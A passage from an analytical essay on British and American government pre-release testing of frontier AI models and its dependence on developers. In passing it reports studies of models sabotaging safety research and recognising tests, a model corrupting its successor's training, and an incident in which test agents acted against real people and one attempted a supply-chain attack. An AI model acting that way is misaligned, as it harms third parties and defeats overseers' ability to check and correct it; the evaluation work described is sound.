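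AISI also studied whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. Two companies that both worked with AISI thus gave it different levels of access for the same study.

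### Mythos Preview and CAISI's agreements in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, so the European Union's regulators did not get it. AISI published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

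The tests were much harder than those of 2024. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

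Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved attacking operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck earlier, on ordinary computer systems.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results, which came out on 13 May, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, makes clear:

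| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. If so, one test before release isn't enough, since a company can improve a model considerably without giving it a new name. A government would need continuing access, and AISI could not count on that. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

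The simulations were also easier than real attacks because there were no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business networks once it had a way in, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones.

Some of AISI's shorter tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process on each, so AISI had trouble measuring how much better the model was than its predecessors. To solve this problem, AISI needed harder tests rather than more access, and it had begun to build them.

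In Washington, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail about access than the 2024 US announcement did. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government could take part.

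AISI apparently had no version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reduced safeguards when it tested the model in June 2024. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* points out that Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, and infers that AISI had only the shallowest access. Access had improved substantially by 2026, when American testers often did not have to spend their limited time getting past refusals.

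CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is harder to assess because it covers work both before and after release, and NIST did not list the models or break the figure down. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could be dangerous. But it also means the public can't check the value of most of this testing or tell whether any company withheld its most capable model.

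### What testers could not see

In both joint tests of 2024, the institutes relied on black-box access. Their reports list no examination of the weights, the training data or the companies' internal safety rules. Government testers later received versions with fewer safeguards and full chains of thought, which let them see more, but none of the announcements mentions officials inspecting the weights, training data or internal safety rules.

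Without access to a model's training data, testers can't be sure what a good score means. The model may have seen a public hacking challenge and its solution during training, and so remember the answer rather than work it out. AISI partly reduced this problem by writing its own tasks, which made up 32 of its 47 hacking challenges in 2024. But it could not check whether the training data contained very similar tasks.

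A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. A tester with the weights can look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity. Souly and colleagues measured how well models could tell a test from real use. A chain of thought can help, since a model may write that it suspects a test, but it can also suspect one without writing so. Testers who see neither the reasoning nor the weights can judge only from the model's behaviour.

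Internal rules matter because a company can make a risky model less dangerous by controlling how people use it. Hacking challenges would not show whether a company's monitoring covers every use of a model or how staff respond to worrying behaviour, which are two examples from Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

Apollo also objects to testing only the final version shortly before release. A model pursuing its own aims could do damage while the company was still using it only internally, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Even so, the argument holds for any risk that arises inside the company, because a government test a few weeks before release would come too late.

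Because of these gaps, black-box tests are much better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out. If a model completes a simulated attack, testers know it can do so, whatever data it was trained on. If it fails, they learn much less, because it might have succeeded with more time or better tools. They also learn almost nothing about whether the company has its most powerful models under control.

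### What METR could see inside Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has received broader access than any that the British or American government has publicly described. In February 2026 it began a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. The companies shared material that included their models' raw chains of thought.

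In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the team's findings. Anthropic could, however, require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

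Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic instead wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. The same reasoning would support giving government testers access to that evidence, especially as they already have procedures for handling secrets.

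A METR review published five days later gives some idea of what testers miss when they see only public evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They had begun before the new arrangement and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. The older terms allowed Anthropic to block publication, but it removed nothing.

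They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made its monitoring look weaker. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

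A single confidential document was enough to change how outside experts at METR saw a company's safeguards. They did not need the model weights or weeks of testing. A government tester who had run every available test on the same models, but had not seen the document, would probably have missed what METR learned from it.

METR had much more to work with in its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether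 its findings depended on the redacted material. This is a useful protection for readers, and neither of the British memoranda of 2025 mentions anything like it.

Anthropic chose to give METR access, and METR has no power to act on what it finds. OpenAI's arrangement was narrower. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they got less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

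## Did working with companies make governments more expert or more reliant?

METR can study Anthropic from the inside only as long as Anthropic agrees, and government testers are in much the same position. But testers keep what they learn, even if a company ends their access. By late 2026 Britain had become far more expert, though it still relied on developers for access to unreleased models. The United States spent much less on its institute. In June 2026 the White House reportedly stopped the institute from publishing its findings, and it gave an important part of the work to an intelligence agency.

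### How Britain hired its experts

AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Two years later it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Its budget seems to have grown much less than its staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding at about $15 million this year and AISI's at almost six times that, which would be close to the £65 million a year ministers promised in 2023.

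To grow this fast, AISI needed an exemption from the normal hiring rules. The civil service usually fills jobs through open competition, while leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government recruitment, describes in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) how AISI brought it this problem in 2024. The Commission let AISI fill a small number of specialist jobs without open competition, provided that candidates went through several technical and behavioural interviews. It later raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

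AISI also pays well by government standards. In June 2026 it advertised for a head of research at £230,000 to £240,000 a year (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). The top salary for the official in charge of AI across the whole department was £174,000 (Civil Service World, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still pays less than the private sector.

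AISI drew its staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, The Star reported. Its staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So much of AISI's expertise came from hiring, and Britain could have hired many of these people without any voluntary deal. But the deals probably made hiring easier, since AISI offers staff "priority access to top models" on its recruitment page.

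Some of this expertise has spread through government. Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, became the department's interim head of AI, and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister.

### Tools and fixes

AISI has published much of the software it uses for testing. These are some of the main releases, from the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*:

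| Released | Tool | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Inspect | Running tests on a model: setting tasks, giving the model tools and scoring its answers |
| November 2024 | Inspect Evals | Dozens of ready-made tests |
| October 2025 | ControlArena | Experiments on keeping an untrustworthy AI system under control |
| June 2026 | Engineering Playbook | Parts of the software behind AISI's own testing |
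| By October 2026 | Transect and optstop | Following what an AI agent did in a long test, and ending a test once the result is precise enough |

No AI developer can withdraw Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

The flaws that developers fixed are better evidence that the testing itself was useful. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. Transformer reported that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so these lists are more convincing than AISI's praise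 of its own work.

Safeguards have improved too. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any subject, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The testers still broke every system they tried. Developers were also working on their defences, so not all of the improvement is due to AISI.

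AISI has also learned from its own mistakes. In 2026, AI agents that AISI was running in a routine cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its test systems and investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. Few officials could have learned from a company's summary how hard such agents are to contain.

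### Where Britain still relies on the companies

AISI still depends on the developer's consent and timetable for access to unreleased models. DSIT reported that AISI had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers" but did not give their terms. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

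When AISI finds a problem, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. Keeping this private makes sense, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it would help criminals. Security researchers treat ordinary software flaws similarly. But an outsider often learns what AISI found only if AISI or the company chooses to publish it, and can't easily tell what they left out.

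The movement of staff is harder to judge. A researcher from OpenAI knows how a developer trains and tests its models, and may know which questions the company would prefer not to answer. The researcher may also have absorbed the company's view of which risks matter, or hope to go back. People have moved out of government too, such as Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI and is now founding an AI startup in San Francisco. One such career is weak evidence that anyone softened a finding. A government that refused to hire from the companies would also have had few experienced people to choose from.

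### What experts say about industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

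| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to people of high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The fourth and fifth channels are the most relevant to a testing institute, which gets much of its information from developers and hires people who admire them or used to work for them. But the numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel, so they don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. Seventeen interviews are also too few to put much weight on the difference between, say, nine and seven.

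The study partly supports both answers. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government to protect against industry influence, and AISI is probably the clearest example of a government doing so. They also recommend independent funding and more transparency. Taxpayers fund AISI, but its access agreements are mostly secret.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, made the most sustained criticism of AISI's approach. In May 2024, after speaking to dozens of people who worked on AI testing, the Ada Lovelace Institute described the voluntary system as "testing without teeth". It had several objections:

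- Testers mostly sent the model questions and could not see its training data.
- A company could supply one version for testing and release another that behaved differently.
- Tests of a model in a laboratory reveal little about the safety of a product built on it.
- AISI could not block a release or attach conditions to it.

The second objection soon applied to OpenAI, which gave testers an early version of o1 that differed from the one it released. The institute wanted Parliament to let AISI demand models, training data and documents, and to let AISI and other regulators block unsafe releases. It said testing is only meaningful if a regulator can keep a product off the market. The GPT-5 fixes are evidence against this, because OpenAI made them even though nobody could have stopped the release. But the decision was still OpenAI's, which was the narrower complaint.

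By July 2026 the institute had a much higher opinion of AISI's skills, but its opinion of AISI's legal position had not improved. It credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, but said that AISI still depended on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It now wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. Transformer describes AISI a little more favourably, as feeding into regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre.

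The government's general defence is that cooperation works. In a parliamentary answer in March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that working closely with companies allowed the two sides to share information and reduce risks, and that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities. This was months before the July report, so he was not replying to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute would accept most of what he said, but it objects to what happens when a company refuses to cooperate or ignores a finding.

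### The American institute loses ground

CAISI had fewer than a third as many staff as AISI in 2026. Congress provided $10 million of its $15 million in funding, the same amount as in 2024, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Transformer nevertheless describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on models at OpenAI.

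In the documents where companies credited AISI with finding flaws in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, they mentioned no flaws found by CAISI. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since CAISI can test models in classified settings, and Anthropic had thanked both institutes for their help in 2025. But AISI's larger staff and budget would be a simple explanation for the difference.

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but the administration then reversed the decision (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to Transformer, the White House removed him after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). The government apparently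 lost Burns's expertise because it had fallen out with his former employer, whereas critics of such appointments usually worry that the appointee will favour the company.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) at the end of the month asked the White House to let CAISI publish again.

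In July, despite the pause, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But a pause on reports about American models would weaken outside scrutiny even if CAISI's own experts learned as much as before.

### Who checks the National Security Agency?

The new order, Executive Order 14409, gave the most important judgement to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems. The NSA's director helps set a classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities, then decides which models meet it. The government asks participating developers for early access to those models.

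The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) to one official both setting the standard and applying it. If the standard is badly designed, or the NSA misjudges a model, no outside expert could notice. The federation accepts that the work may have to stay secret, but it wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are outside organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

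Under the proposal, such a center would assess the model and the agencies would still make the final decision. The centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, which matters when the government may have a model for only 30 days.

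The centers would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A laboratory that depends on defense contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA it is wrong, but it would probably still catch some technical errors. The government would also have a second group of people who knew how to test these models.

### What a government keeps if access ends

Britain briefly lost access to new models in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold them from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. During that time AISI published a study of how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated attacks, and an account of its new security measures. Much of this work must have started earlier, and 17 days is too short to show what a long interruption would do.

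A government would keep its test software and records of past tests. Its staff could still apply their experience to released models, especially open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

AISI could even use open-weight models to learn something about closed models it had no access to. In July 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So testers without special access could still study abilities close to the frontier, but several months late.

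AI capabilities can change substantially in several months. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, and by May 2026 it thought the pace had quickened. AISI's knowledge of the newest models would therefore go out of date first. It would also lose the chance to have flaws like those in GPT-5 fixed before the public could exploit them.

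If AISI lost access to the best models, its experts might stay for a while. But AISI can't match private salaries, and that access is one of the things it offers instead. After a year or two without it, AISI would probably still have its tools but fewer people who know how to use them.

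## Did relying on voluntary access weaken Britain's position?

When AISI lost early access to new American models in September 2026, ministers had no law that let them demand it back. Labour had promised such a law more than two years earlier.

### The law Labour promised

The new Labour government set out its plans for Parliament in the King's Speech of July 2024. It said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but did not list a bill. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and establish AISI as a statutory body at arm's length from ministers.

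Ministers first planned to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024. It would have required companies to hand over models to AISI for testing, The Guardian reported at the time. In February 2025 the newspaper reported that the bill had slipped to the summer, because ministers wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June ministers postponed it for at least another year and planned a much larger bill that would also cover developers' use of copyrighted work. Work on compulsory pre-release testing then lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister.

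Some MPs tried to deal with AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services from cyberattacks. In a committee debate in February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*), an MP asked whether the next King's Speech might revive an AI bill, but the chair ruled that this was not relevant. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, shared the concern about AI but resisted amendments that would have named AI in the bill's reporting duties, because the duties did not name any other risk.

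So when Andy Burnham's government faced its first serious dispute over access, AISI still had no legal powers.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September 2026, without giving it to AISI beforehand. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times's finding that comparable American organisations did get access. Claude 3 was an earlier case in 2024, so the Financial Times wasn't quite right to call this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. But AISI was new in 2024. By 2026 it had tested several of Anthropic's models before release, so its inexperience could not explain the refusal.

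At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5, so Anthropic had not singled out Britain.

The British government reacted mildly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and pointed to the GPT-6 Astra test. The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared American developers were turning protectionist. A public complaint would have done little good, because ministers could not demand the model and AISI would need Anthropic's cooperation for the next one.

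On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

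The official's last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished with both models. It is also unclear whether the request explains why Anthropic left AISI out with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access at home and abroad, which suggests that Washington had some say in who got access. But Anthropic did not publicly explain AISI's exclusion, and it declined to comment to Politico.

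On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters relayed the report in a story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but had no immediate comment from the president's representatives or the two companies.

The next day, in a written statement to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said ministers had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models for AISI before their release. The effort included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations in New York. Narayan said AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

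The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so Narayan's example, a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, does not show that AISI had regained early access to those companies' models. He also did not say whether the test had begun before the model's release.

### Needing Washington's permission as well

Until September, AISI had seemed to need only a developer's consent to get access to a model. It then also needed the White House not to object, and it had much less to offer the White House than a company. The White House has its own testers, and in September it wanted them to go first. Ministers therefore had to raise access with the United States through diplomacy, where it presumably competed with Britain's other requests.

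The White House had only made a request, but the companies had good reason to comply, because in June the US government had used export restrictions to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

Labour's law might not have helped much in this case, even if it had passed in 2025. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, so there were no British sales to block. An American company facing conflicting demands from two governments would probably obey the one that controls its exports. A British law would have been more useful against the kind of refusal AISI met in early 2024, when no government had asked the companies to withhold access.

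People who follow AI policy drew different lessons from the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a group of foreign institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that waits for volunteers "has no teeth".

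The October reversal counts against the bleakest reading of McBride's argument, since Washington was evidently willing to tolerate British testing. But it does not guarantee Britain access to the next model. Newton-Rex is right that AISI could not insist on access, though a legal power to require it works badly against a company that is doing what its own government asked.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, an American review could not fully replace a British one, and the withholding may also have left the model's users in the United States worse off.

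### The October amendment

On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates regulations from 2018. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that these regulations impose security and reporting duties on essential services such as energy, transport, water and health. They also cover some digital businesses, including search engines and cloud providers.

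The bill was already far advanced. It entered the Commons in November 2025 and passed to the Lords in June 2026, and peers examined it in committee in early September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Peers had pressed the government on AI before it acted. In August Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions, to find out whether it covered chatbots and the large language models behind them (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Papers published by UK Parliament show that another amendment, from Lord Clement-Jones, refers to a proposed clause that would have given AISI itself "standards, inspection and enforcement powers". The clause was much closer to what Labour had promised in 2024.

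Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, presented the government's own clause as a broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world, whereas the government presented it as a measure to protect essential services. A week before the amendment, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they wanted to protect hospitals and utilities, including from AI systems that evade human control. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment itself as a way to understand AI-related security incidents and stop them from happening again.

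The two descriptions fit together once one separates the companies the clause could reach from what officials could do to them.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which developers could it reach? | Those anywhere in the world whose models essential services or data centres use, as "critical suppliers" |
| What could officials do? | Inspect the company, test its platforms and require it to test its models |
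| What if a company refused? | The government could impose sanctions |
| What has to happen first? | The bill has to become law, and the government plans secondary legislation and a consultation with industry |

Smith is right that the powers could be broad and could apply abroad, but they cover a developer only if it matters to an essential service. If an electricity company used an American model to help run its network, a regulator could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, and officials could then ask a great deal of it. They could not use the same powers against a developer merely because its next model might help someone make a pathogen.

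This makes the clause awkward to use for pre-release testing, since no hospital or power station depends on a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. Officials might be able to require a developer that already supplies essential services to test its next model too, but that depends on how ministers write the detailed rules. The existing regime also relies on regulators for each sector, such as Ofgem for energy, rather than on AISI.

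For the most serious breaches, the bill as introduced in 2025 allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. If the same scale applied to AI developers, a company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million.

Smith objected to how ministers introduced the clause. They tabled it at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, so 26 October was probably the only real chance to debate it. Her objection was reasonable, especially because so much would depend on secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend.

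Narayan had changed his position since February, when he did not want the bill to name AI as a risk. The September dispute may have contributed, but in October he cited AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents that act beyond their instructions as his reasons. He did not present the bill as a way to secure AISI's access.

### The committee and the business secretary

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The second was a "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee agreed its report three weeks after the government tabled its clause, so it evidently did not think the clause filled that gap. It also found that Britain had no power to halt a model's deployment, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, and too little control over developers' internal use of models.

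Part of the committee's case is that decisions about which risks to accept belong to a government that answers to Parliament. Under voluntary access, a company can make some of those decisions for everyone by choosing what AISI sees. The committee wanted a combination of measures, including targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) made a good argument for combining expertise with law. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, whose four inspectors had a right to enter the mills but had thousands to cover. Britain's position on frontier models in 2026 was almost the reverse, with more than 100 technical specialists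 but no law that entitled them to examine a model.

Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but when he addressed the companies, he could only appeal to them. He told them they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds made the opposing argument in a BBC interview on 6 December, when he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He argued that most of these models come from the United States and China, so a British law could do little to slow their development but might leave Britain without access to them. Britain would then lack technology it needed to deal with the risks, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

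A day earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), had told a conference in Doha that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She wanted such evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. She also compared worldwide spending on AI, more than £2 trillion a year, with AISI's £80 million. An international agreement could satisfy both her and Reynolds, who objected to Britain acting alone. The government hopes to reach one, which it calls the Manchester Compact, when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham has not ruled out introducing protections before those talks end.

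Reynolds was concerned about a real problem. The committee also acknowledged that most developers of the most advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The government now wants to test frontier models and also depends on them for its own cyber defence. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. This dependence gives the government more to lose if a developer stops supplying the models, however good its testers are.

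But his argument is stronger against a law that slows development than against one that requires access. Testers could examine a model while the developer prepares it for sale, as AISI already does when a company agrees. A legal requirement might still delay some British releases, particularly if a company had to wait for AISI's results. Parliament could reduce that risk by setting a time limit for testing, or by requiring access without making release conditional on it.

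Even though Britain had passed no law on frontier models by September 2026, AISI had still lost early access to some of them. A law might give companies another reason to withhold models, but they already had reasons to do so under the voluntary arrangements.

### How often do models reach Britain late?

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith cites both figures as proof that regulatory friction already delays British access.

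These figures give Reynolds only limited support. Britain had no law on frontier models, so such a law cannot explain why 7 percent of releases were delayed or blocked there. Data protection rules or commercial decisions to launch in the largest market first might explain some of them. The EU does have a law that covers general-purpose models, and its figure was four percentage points higher. If that law caused the whole difference, a similar one in Britain might delay or block about four more releases in every hundred. That estimate is probably too high, because the EU differs from Britain in other ways, including its competition rules for large technology platforms.

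An average can also mislead because a delay to one model that is unusually good at finding security flaws might harm Britain more than delays to a dozen minor updates. The figures also cover only releases to customers. AISI could get a model early that British customers get late, or the reverse, as happened with Claude 3.

### Was reliance the reason for the delay?

AISI already depended on voluntary access when Labour promised to make access compulsory, so this reliance did not stop ministers from planning a law. In 2024 officials even recommended a law on the grounds that it would help AISI work with more companies, which suggests they did not fear it would drive the companies away.

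The government reportedly first postponed the bill because of relations with Washington and its wish to attract AI companies. The dispute over copyright, which had little to do with AISI, contributed a good deal to the second postponement. These explanations fit the timing better than a fear of losing test access. A minister who wanted data centres and good relations with President Trump would have had reason to delay the bill even if AISI had never tested an unreleased model.

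Reliance on the companies may still have made it easier for ministers to delay the bill. AISI's access improved a great deal between 2024 and early 2026, and ministers could cite its work as evidence that cooperation was enough. The bill would have looked more urgent if companies had kept refusing access, as several did in early 2024. Voluntary access could plausibly have weakened the case for a law in this way, but this is hard to prove because a government that preferred growth to regulation would have cited the same successes.

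The events of autumn 2026 offer a little evidence. If ministers had mainly been afraid of AISI losing access, they would probably not have proposed new powers over foreign developers eight days after The Telegraph reported that Washington had relented. Reynolds's argument in December shows fear of losing access more openly than anything British ministers said in 2023, but he was worried more about the technology British organisations use than about the models AISI tests. Those organisations would depend on that technology even if every AISI test were compulsory.

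Whatever its cause, the delay probably weakened Britain's position by making the threat of a law less credible. A company negotiating with AISI in November 2024 had good reason to expect a law within a year or so. By September 2026 ministers had postponed the bill twice and let the work on compulsory testing lapse, so the same company could reasonably have thought a law much less likely.

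## Did dependence weaken the United States government's position?

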